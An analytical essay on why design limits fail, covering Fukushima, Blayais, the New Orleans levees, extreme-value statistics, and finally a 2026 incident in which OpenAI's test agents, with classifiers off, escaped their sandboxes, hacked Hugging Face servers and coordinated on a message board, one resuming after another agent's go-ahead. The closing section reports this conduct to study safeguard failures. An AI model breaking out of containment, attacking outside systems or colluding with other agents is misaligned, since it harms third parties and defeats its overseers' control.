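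The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, points out that NISA did not receive the 2008 simulations until a meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

### One wave and thirteen generators

When the earthquake began at 14:46 on 11 March, the three reactors in operation shut down automatically. The shaking damaged power lines and substations and cut the plant off from the grid. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the cooling systems need electricity to run or to be controlled, so emergency diesel generators started at all six units. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed.

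The first wave came about 40 minutes later and reached 4 to 5 metres. The sea walls, designed for 5.5 metres, stopped it. About ten minutes after that, a wave of 14 to 15 metres poured over them. TEPCO (2011) estimated that the water around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 was between 1.5 and 5.5 metres deep.

The plant had thirteen emergency generators. Ten relied on seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the pumps on the shore that supplied it. The other three were cooled by air and could have run without the pumps. The two serving Units 2 and 4 apparently stayed dry on the ground floor of their building, but the electrical equipment that connected them to the plant was in the basement and flooded. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current.

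Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several protections that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose a plant has two generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose that one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both generators. The chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the flood. A third generator in the same basement, or even a thirteenth, would almost eliminate the risk from independent failures but would not reduce the risk from the flood.

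The reactors' batteries were meant to supply power for eight hours if alternating current was lost. But the flood also reached the batteries, panels or connections of Units 1, 2 and 4, and their battery power faded within 10 to 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors, and they had no procedure for losing alternating current and battery power at the same time.

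At Unit 1, operators had been switching a cooling system off and on to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly. They had just closed one of its valves when the power failed. Without instruments they could not tell which valves were open, and they first tried to restart the system about three hours later. They also prepared to pump in water with firefighting equipment, but the equipment could inject water only at low pressure, and the valves that would have lowered the pressure inside the reactor needed electricity and compressed air. The IAEA estimates that the core was damaged four to five hours after the tsunami. Water first entered the reactor after about 12 hours, probably because molten fuel had breached the reactor vessel and released the pressure.

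Nuclear designers rely on "defence in depth", a series of protections in which each level is meant to stop an accident that has got past the one before. At Fukushima, the flood simultaneously disabled the equipment for normal operation, for correcting faults and for controlling accidents. The next level, the measures for dealing with a severe accident, depended on instruments and valves that had lost the same power supply.

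Some equipment lasted much longer than it was designed to. At Unit 2, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam kept the fuel covered for about 68 hours without battery power, although it was specified for only four. That delayed core melting until about 76 hours after the tsunami, compared with 43 hours at Unit 3. Operators used the surviving generator at Unit 6 to cool both Unit 5 and Unit 6, and neither was badly damaged. About 150,000 people still had to leave their homes.

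### What TEPCO and its regulator knew

The National Diet of Japan's commission called the Fukushima Daiichi accident "manmade". It found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at the plant. They also knew that a wave higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce these risks, but gave it no specific instructions.

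NISA had also told operators that they did not need to consider a station blackout, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The regulator left plans for severe accidents to the companies, which considered internal problems such as human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis. A check of the plant against new earthquake guidelines was due in June 2009, but TEPCO moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority.

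Scientists outside the company were worried too. Geologists had found evidence that a tsunami in 869 had flooded the coast of north-eastern Japan. In June 2009 the tsunami researcher Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel on nuclear safety that it was unacceptable to leave that tsunami out of its discussion.

The commission blames the inaction on self-interest, since new rules could have interrupted plant operations and weakened TEPCO's position in lawsuits. The IAEA instead emphasises a shared belief that Japanese plants were already safe, which discouraged people from questioning them. The commission used its legal powers to obtain evidence of NISA's dealings with the companies, so its account of the motives deserves considerable weight. But a sincere belief in the plant's safety would also have made the delays easier to defend inside the company.

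### The flood at Blayais

TEPCO could have learned about flooding from France. On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove waves from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Blayais nuclear plant. The water flooded the basements of two fuel buildings, according to *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, a report by EPTA, a network of European parliamentary technology offices. Two of the four reactors shut down, and the authorities rated the event level 2 on the international scale, which runs to 7.

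The French method for choosing a design flood was more demanding than the one at Fukushima. According to the French nuclear regulator ASNR, engineers had to compare three combinations of flood and tide for a plant on an estuary and take the highest water level. The first two paired an extremely high tide with either a river flood or a sea surge expected once in a thousand years. The third combined a moderate tide with a large river flood and the collapse of a dam. For Blayais, the design level was 5.02 metres above the French reference level, and the dikes facing the estuary rose to 5.2 metres.

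None of these combinations included wind waves. Aelbrecht, Benoit and Allilaire, who studied new defences for the plant, say these waves played a key role in the flood. The dikes might have held back the same tide and surge without the waves, but the storm produced both the surge and the waves.

The water disabled the pumps in Units 1 and 2 that would inject emergency cooling water at low pressure and those that would spray water inside the containment buildings. The storm had also interrupted the plant's connections to the grid, which would have made an accident requiring those pumps even harder to handle. No such accident happened, and the operators kept the reactors cool with other equipment. Aelbrecht and his co-authors concluded that the flood had not compromised the overall safety of the systems.

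A safety review in 1998 had called for higher dikes, but the plant's owner, Electricité de France (EDF), had postponed the work until 2002. After the flood, EDF finished studies for a new sea wall by October 2000 and recalculated the design flood at all its sites. Other European countries also strengthened their defences. Japan had further warnings of its own, including one in 2007, when an earthquake broke a fire-extinguishing pipe at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and water flooded a reactor building.

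### New Orleans and the walls that broke early

Congress authorised the hurricane defences of New Orleans in 1965, and the Army Corps of Engineers designed them around a model storm, the "standard project hurricane". *New Orleans’ flood protection system* (2014), an article by the local news organisation The Lens, traces the storm's definition to a government report. The storm was supposed to combine the most severe weather conditions "considered reasonably characteristic of the region". The Corps expected such a storm on the Louisiana coast about once in 200 years. Congress amended the law seven times between 1974 and 2000 but never changed the standard.

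"Reasonably characteristic" gives planners a lot of discretion. Legal Planet notes that they left out some historic hurricanes as outliers. A levee ought to be ready for exactly these storms, unless there is reason to think the records are wrong.

When Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, New Orleans's flood defences broke in about 50 places and roughly 80 per cent of the city flooded. The US National Academies distinguished two kinds of failure. In some areas the surge rose above the level the defences were authorised to withstand and ran over the top. Elsewhere the walls broke even though the water stayed below that level.

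The second kind included four large breaches in "I-walls". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*, the Corps concluded in 2006 that these breaches had caused 65 per cent of the flooding in the area. An I-wall is a thin concrete wall on top of an earthen levee, with steel sheets driven into the ground beneath it. The Corps had misjudged the strength of the soil under some of these walls. As the canal rose, the water pushed the wall back and opened a gap on the wet side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the buried part of the wall, and the weak soil slid. The Corps had seen such a gap open in a 1985 test of a full-sized wall elsewhere in Louisiana, but it did not allow for the effect in its designs for the city.

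The Corps admitted that the project "was a system in name only". It had built the defences piecemeal over 40 years, and parts were unfinished. Some walls stood lower than intended because the land was sinking and surveyors had measured from outdated reference points. One team of independent engineers estimated that the defences as they stood would probably have failed in a storm of a size expected once in 30 to 75 years.

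A flood wall that is sound but too low needs a different remedy from one that breaks below its design level. Engineers can raise the sound wall or prepare for the overflow, but specifying a higher design level for the weak one doesn't help until someone finds out why it was weak. To tell which kind of failure occurred, investigators need to know both how much water the wall was designed to hold and how high the water stood when it failed.

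The distinction also applies to AI safeguards. A classifier built to stop novices is defective if novices get past it, but a team of experts may be beyond what it was designed to stop. A developer that has not specified whom the classifier should stop cannot easily tell these failures apart, and may announce plans for more severe threats when it needs to fix the classifier.

### Shaking past the limit in Virginia

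On 23 August 2011, five months after Fukushima, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia. The plant's designers had worked from the region's earthquake history and assumed a peak ground acceleration of 0.12 g for structures built on rock, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Instruments at the base of a reactor building recorded about 0.26 g in one horizontal direction. This was the first earthquake to exceed the design basis of an operating American reactor.

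Both reactors shut down and the plant lost its outside power. Four emergency diesel generators started. One soon stopped because of a coolant leak, but the other three kept running, and the operators had another backup to connect. Some spent-fuel casks, each weighing more than 100 tonnes, slid several centimetres across their concrete pad. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in November. Newer estimates already put the earthquake hazard in the eastern United States higher than older designs had assumed, so this exceedance was not a complete surprise either.

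North Anna withstood the earthquake partly because the strong shaking lasted only about three seconds, and much of it was too rapid to move large structures very far. Peak acceleration is a convenient design value, but a short, sharp jolt that exceeds it can do less harm than a longer earthquake with a lower peak. The plant also had margin because its engineers had made cautious assumptions about the strength of materials and equipment.

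The shaking under the reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi was also significantly stronger than the original design estimates, which were about 0.25 to 0.29 g of ground acceleration for Units 1 to 5. The IAEA found no sign of notable earthquake damage to safety equipment, and credits the conservatism of Japanese earthquake design. Designers had to assume three times the static earthquake load used for ordinary buildings, so they used about 0.47 g for the structures, regardless of the local earthquake history.

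The parliamentary commission was less sure. TEPCO had not carried out the reinforcement that newer guidelines called for at Units 1 to 3, and the commission thought the earthquake might have opened a small leak in Unit 1. Nobody could inspect the pipes inside. Japan's new regulator, the NRA, later found no plant data that indicated a coolant leak between the earthquake and the tsunami. The evidence therefore favours the IAEA's view, and the plant withstood an earthquake beyond its design limits but not the tsunami that also exceeded them.

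That difference came from margin. Concrete and steel can usually bend or crack before they collapse, so a little more shaking tends to do a little more damage. Water rising against the edge of a site does almost nothing to the buildings until it reaches ground level, and then it runs into the basements. Engineers use the term "cliff-edge effect" for a large jump in harm when a limit is slightly exceeded, and the IAEA regards it as intrinsic to barriers that water can overtop. Assessing the danger of exceeding a limit therefore requires looking at what happens just beyond it, as well as how likely it is to hold.

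### Causes the cases share

Short earthquake records misled the designers in Japan. Their data for the area began in 1611, but large tsunamis had flooded the region around the plant only about once every thousand years, so a 400-year record was more likely than not to miss one. Geologists can extend the record by looking for sand that old tsunamis left inland, and engineers can use earthquake data from similar coasts. Both kinds of evidence were available before 2011. In New Orleans, the planners excluded some relevant storms that were already in their records.

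Planners also tended to treat hazards one at a time. Japanese operators normally added only the high tide to the calculated height of a tsunami. The civil engineers' method treated other effects, such as floating debris, as less important than the height of the water, yet debris at Fukushima blocked workers and fire engines. Japan had separate plans for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, with no coordinated arrangements for both at once. Earthquake damage made the plant's emergency centre, only five kilometres away, hard to bring into use, and radiation forced staff to abandon it within days.

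Common-cause failure took a different form in New Orleans, because a ring of levees protects a city only if every section holds, while a reactor may be safe as long as one of its emergency generators works. Each added section is another place where the ring can break, and an error in a standard wall design is repeated wherever engineers use that design. For both levees and reactors, the number of protections is a poor measure of safety unless someone also examines what could defeat many of them together.

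In all four cases, somebody had evidence of the problem before the event. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators start from the disaster and rarely count the warnings that came to nothing. A company cannot rebuild a plant each time a researcher suggests that a larger tsunami is possible. International House of Japan (2026) still reports a judgement that a stronger safety culture, in which people routinely challenged assumptions, might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami and keep the reactors cool.

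TEPCO wanted to settle the science behind the 15-metre estimate before it acted. EDF accepted that its dikes were too low but still put off raising them. Both companies could have taken smaller steps in the meantime. At Fukushima, for example, vital electrical equipment stood in basements without watertight compartments. TEPCO could have sealed those rooms or moved some of the equipment uphill while the civil engineers were still debating the trench.

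## Why planned worst cases come out too low

TEPCO and the Army Corps of Engineers made mistakes that other engineers could have caught. A planner who avoids all such mistakes can still set the limit too low because of the arithmetic of rare events, errors in the planner's own calculation, or who pays for protection.

### Many years and many sites

Engineers usually describe a rare event, such as the 100-year flood, by its return period. A plant beside a river runs the same yearly risk for as long as it operates. For a return period of T years and an operating life of L years, the chance of at least one exceedance is

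1 − (1 − 1/T)ᴸ

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year, and raising it to the power L gives the chance of getting through all of them. A plant built for the 100-year flood has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of facing a larger one over 40 years. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025), a statistical paper, reverses the calculation. The designer chooses an acceptable chance over the structure's whole life, then finds the level that meets it. A designer who accepts 5 per cent over 40 years has to build for the 780-year flood.

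The same formula works across sites. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 plants, each built for the 10,000-year flood and running for 40 years. That makes 4,000 plant-years. The chance of a flood beyond the design basis at any one plant is only 0.4 per cent, but the chance of one somewhere among the 100 is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is again 33 per cent.

This calculation treats the plants as independent. If they all stood on the same river and flooded together, the chance of any exceedance in 40 years would drop to 0.4 per cent, but an exceedance would flood all 100 plants at once. The expected number of flooded plants is 0.4 in both cases. A planner who looks only at the chance of an exceedance will therefore find a shared cause reassuring, even though it makes the bad year far worse.

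The assumption that events are independent over time can also fail, especially when the hazard is a person. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to steal passwords. Someone whose first 100 attempts fail will design the next one differently. A model that treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution therefore underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

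### The worst on record

The formula above also assumes the return period is known, but nobody has 10,000 years of flood records. Planners often start from the worst event on record instead. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calls this the Lucretius fallacy, after the Roman poet who described a man who thinks the biggest river he has seen is the biggest there is. *Extreme Value Theory and Applications*, the proceedings of a 1993 conference at NIST, the American standards institute, warns in its preface that designers who rely on the past's worst case "are not really prepared for the future".

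The 29 per cent chance given earlier, for a wall built exactly to a century's record and used for 40 years, is one case of a simple rule. Take the highest water level of each year, for n past years and m future ones, and suppose these yearly maxima are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The chance that the highest of them all falls in the future is then

m / (n + m)

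Wilks, in *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, proved the rule for independent draws from any continuous distribution, so a planner doesn't need to know what the distribution looks like. With a century of data, an owner can be 95 per cent confident that the record will stand for only about the next five years. The same confidence over the life of a 40-year plant would take 760 years of data. But there is also a 5 per cent chance that the century's record will last another 1,900 years, and the average wait for a new record is infinite. If water has not topped a wall for decades, that may be luck.

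Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it still fails when the order of values matters, as in a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) reports that records in a random walk become rare much more slowly than the rule for independent draws predicts, and that they cluster, with one record making another more likely at the next step. A planner who responds to a new record by building for an event of that size may soon have to build again.

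The rule also gives only the chance that the next event will be worse, not how much worse it will be. Taleb makes this point about the high-water mark of the 1910 Paris flood. The river will pass that mark some day, and risk managers have to decide how far above it to seek protection.

### How much harm lies past the cut-off

Suppose a planner does know the distribution of harm and sets a cut-off at a level that events very rarely exceed. How much harm the cut-off leaves out depends on how quickly larger events become rarer. Statisticians often describe extreme losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event's harm exceeds x is

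(minimum harm / x)^α

The number α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the share of all expected harm that comes from events beyond a cut-off is

(cut-off / minimum harm)^(1 − α)

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same expression for the share of a country's wealth held by people with more than a given fortune, though his exponent is the tail index plus one. If the cut-off is 100 times the minimum fortune, people above it hold 10 per cent of the wealth (100^(−0.5)) when the tail index is 1.5, and 63 per cent (100^(−0.1)) when it is 1.1.

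The table below compares these with an exponential distribution, whose tail is thin because each further step in harm cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. The two exponential rows have the same average harm as the two heaviest-tailed Pareto rows.

| Distribution of harm per event | Average harm, as a multiple of the minimum | Events beyond the cut-off | Share of expected harm beyond it |
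|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 160 | 63% |
| Exponential | 3 | 1 in 300 trillion | About 0.00000000001% |
| Exponential | 11 | 1 in 8,900 | 0.1% |

When the tail index is 1.1, safeguards that handle the smallest 159 of every 160 events still leave most of the expected harm unaddressed. If the tail were thin and the average harm were the same, a planner who ignored everything beyond that cut-off would miss only a thousandth of the expected harm.

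Some measured losses have even heavier tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, with six of eight business lines below 1. At an index of 1 or less, the average is mathematically infinite. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but very large losses can still account for much of the average. Suppose losses have an index of exactly 1 and range from $1 million to $1 trillion. Each tenfold band, such as $1 million to $10 million, then contributes the same expected loss. A cut-off at $100 million leaves out four of the six bands, and so two-thirds of the total. At an index of 0.65, each band contributes more than twice as much as the one below it.

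Past averages are a poor guide in such a distribution. Newman explains that the average of any one sample may be fairly small, but an occasional sample must have an enormous average. Most planners will have a sample without the enormous event, so they will underestimate the hazard.

These calculations depend on the shape of the tail, and experts can disagree about it even when they use the same data. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in 72 major epidemics over about 2,500 years and concluded that the distribution was extremely fat-tailed. Taleb puts the tail index clearly below 1. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a power law such as the Pareto was possible but that the data gave no evidence for it. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted the tail equally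 well or better. The choice of distribution greatly affects the estimate of how much harm a cut-off leaves out, and 72 epidemics are too few to settle which is right.

Data on cyberattacks have the same weakness. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on insurance, cites evidence of heavy tails in data breaches and ransomware. For catastrophes that hit many organisations at once, it finds far too few cases to test whether the losses follow a power law.

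More data may not help if the worst attackers are missing from it. Suppose one attack in 1,000 comes from a saboteur who brings down a system that everyone shares, while the others come from thieves who rob single companies. A curve fitted to the incident record, which would be almost all thefts, would describe thefts accurately but underestimate the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes, which would all be sabotage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a result of this form and attributes the bias to the attackers' incentives rather than to the small sample.

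### Errors in the calculation

An analyst may avoid the gaps in the record by calculating the risk from engineering or physics. But the analyst can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

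P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a million, but readers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 10 per cent if it were. The possibility that the calculation is sound contributes just under one in a million to the overall risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation to give one in a billion would hardly change the total.

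Evidence from other fields suggests that 1 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Studies of hospitals found wrong doses in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though the sums are simple and lives depend on them. Experts in the hard sciences make large errors too. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

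Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. Before physicists switched on a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, a safety analysis calculated that the risk of it creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident of not having made a mistake.

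The Brookhaven analysis turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so they still concluded that the experiment was safe. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the formula allows for this through P(X | not A).

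That term is also the argument's weakest point, because it is usually a guess. If the risk after a mistake were one in 10,000 instead of 10 per cent, the total in the example would be only two in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that the number is very hard to estimate, but reply that anyone relying on a tiny probability should also give a reason to think this term is small. That seems right when the possible harm is enormous, but an extra one-in-a-million risk of a house fire would not justify the effort.

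If a calculated risk is one in a million, a mistake in the calculation could mean that the true risk is far higher, but it can't be lower by more than one in a million. Another objection, that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, therefore holds for a calculated risk of 50 per cent but not for one this small.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem considerably. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in 10,000, and the total risk falls from about one in 1,000 to about 11 in a million. However, independence is hard to achieve. Two teams that use different software but rely on the same century of flood records will both be wrong if the records are misleading.

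The nuclear industry's accident record provides a partial check on calculated risks. Operators estimate accident frequencies by listing ways a plant could fail and assigning each a probability, a method called probabilistic safety analysis. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies comparing such estimates with experience have almost universally found that they dramatically understate the risk. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. If every reactor had a risk of one in 100,000 per year, the chance of three or more such events in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about one in 2,000. Three to five events at very different reactors are weak evidence of the risk at a particular modern plant, but they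 are hard to reconcile with very small calculated risks for the industry as a whole.

### Who pays for a higher limit

The owner of a flood wall pays for every extra metre, while the neighbours would bear much of the damage from a flood. Suppose one more metre costs $20 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which $10 million would fall on the owner and $40 million on the town. The town and the owner together would gain $30 million from the extra metre, but the owner would lose $10 million by building it. An owner who considers only money will raise the wall when

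cost < (owner's share of the harm) × (expected harm prevented)

With a share of one-fifth, the owner will turn down any improvement that doesn't prevent at least five times its cost in damage.

Choosing among honest estimates can lower the limit further. Suppose the right design wave is six metres and five unbiased teams estimate it independently. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, the lowest estimate will average about 4.8 metres. An owner who adopts the lowest figure that a competent team will defend will, on average, plan for a wave more than a metre too small.

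The evidence that the cost of protection leads planners to set worst cases too low is mostly indirect. Ord and colleagues think that wanting a particular answer probably biases a project's advocates towards finding it safe and its opponents towards finding it dangerous. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* cites a chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, who said that the industry was overconfident in evaluating risk and often under-reported the severity of accidents. His statement is evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the cost of protection caused it. Japanese power companies helped choose the method for calculating the tsunami their own plants should be designed to withstand, which is closer to direct evidence.

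The incentive to set the limit too low can weaken when owners expect to pay compensation or lose a valuable plant, because they then bear more of the harm. It can reverse for a regulator who gets the blame for floods but doesn't pay for walls, and who therefore has a reason to set the limit too high. AI developers currently write their own frameworks, and Touzet and colleagues say it is unresolved who should model the risks and who should audit the results.

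### When the hazard is growing

The formulas for return periods and records both assume stationarity, meaning that next year's hazard comes from the same distribution as last year's. Growth violates that assumption and makes both results too optimistic.

If the plant built for the 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of a larger flood in its first year, and that chance grows by 5 per cent a year (to 1.05 per cent in the second year), it reaches 6.7 per cent by the fortieth year, and the "100-year" flood has become a 15-year flood. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one larger flood over the forty years is 71 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a constant hazard. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) notes that the return period then depends on the year in which one starts counting. A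 return period therefore needs a date to describe the risk completely.

The record rule gave every year an equal chance of holding the record, but when a hazard is growing, later years have a better chance. Suppose the distribution of attack severity stays the same but the number of attacks grows by 2 per cent a year. The chance that the next 40 years will contain an attack worse than any in the past century is then 58 per cent, compared with 29 per cent without growth. With growth of 10 per cent a year, it is 98 per cent. If the number doubles annually, just over half of all attacks so far will have happened in the latest year, so each year has about an even chance of setting a record, however long the history. *Records in a changing world* shows more generally that in an exponentially growing population, the yearly chance of a record settles at a constant value instead of falling towards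 zero.

A steady rise in severity has a similar effect. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) solves one case exactly and finds that the yearly chance of a new record settles at 1 − e^(−c), where c is the yearly rise divided by the spread of the random variation. If c = 0.1, the chance is 9.5 per cent a year for as long as the trend lasts. Without a trend, the chance in the year after a century of observations would be about 1 per cent.

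Engineers can adjust design limits for a changing climate. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026), a study of offshore wind farms, starts from the 74 per cent chance that a structure built for the 100-year sea state gets through 30 years in a stable climate, then looks for the sea state that gives the same chance in a changing one. *Modelling non-stationarity in asymptotically independent extremes* (2022), which examines heat and drought up to 2080, suggests the more cautious approach of designing for conditions at the end of the period. It also finds that the two extremes are becoming more likely to occur together, so raising each limit separately would not be enough. Both approaches need a forecast of how much the extremes will grow, and if that forecast is too low, the limit will be too low again.

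The share of harm beyond a cut-off can also change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use while the largest possible loss from each one rises. If that continues, the tail index will fall, and a planner who estimated it from early incidents will underestimate the share beyond the cut-off. The formula will still be correct, but if the index falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the share rises from 10 to 63 per cent.

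The arguments about mistaken calculations and about incentives still hold if the hazard is not stable, and both are stronger if it is growing. A model fitted to last decade's conditions is more likely to be wrong about the next decade, which increases P(not A). The owner of the wall also has to pay for another metre every few years, and can save money each time by waiting for better data.

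## AI models that outran the assumptions behind their safeguards

In 2026, AI developers found several times that a model or its test environment did not match the assumptions behind their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Outsiders could check only parts of these accounts, but companies have little reason to invent failures, so their admissions are more credible than the reassurances published with them.

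### The Hugging Face breach

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling, and on a research prototype it never intended to release. To see the models' full capability, it switched off the classifiers that would block such work for customers. It also let some agents (copies of a model working on their own) reason for far longer than customers can.

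OpenAI relied on isolation to make up for the missing safeguards. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to other agents, and fetched software through a shared internal service. OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" when it disclosed the breach on 21 July.

The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. While looking for solutions to their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

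OpenAI had designed its controls to guard against unauthorised network traffic, forbidden destinations and gaps in its monitoring of models' online activity. It later wrote that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that limits on human attention and coordination will slow it. The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, which about 1,200 of them used between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators.

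A single escape does far more harm when agents share discoveries. Suppose each of 1,200 sealed-off agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11 per cent, and the expected number of escapes is 0.12. If the first agent out can show all the others how, the chance of any escape stays the same, but the expected number rises to about 136. OpenAI's sandboxes also relied on one shared service, and many of them used the same login for it. A single failure could therefore affect many sandboxes at once, just as flooding at Fukushima disabled generators whose electrical equipment stood in basements.

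Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and left the message board. Another stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then proceeded when a different agent posted a go-ahead. With so many agents at work, a safeguard that depends on each agent's restraint works only if nearly all of them show it.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote much the same on his blog, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. These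 explanations are compatible, since a test in a sandbox looks low-risk to anyone who underestimates the model's ability to leave it.

OpenAI had foreseen such a breakout in its framework, but it required the matching safeguards only for large-scale internal use. Only Critical models needed safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the plan did not cover the setting in which the breakout happened.

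Staff at OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff told them they did not need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the message board. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

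Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its internal systems on 19 July, and staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) argues that the company's missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that the monitoring system it was running by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The first result is good evidence that the ordinary safeguards matter. The second is weaker, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from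 its investigation to improve its monitoring, and because an alert that reached the on-call staff in June had not ended the run.

Training was part of the cause. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the prototype, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Most of the agents in July already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

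For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI shut down the prototype, locked away its weights and paused some training. It extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Regulators might not hear of a similar incident elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover models kept for internal use.

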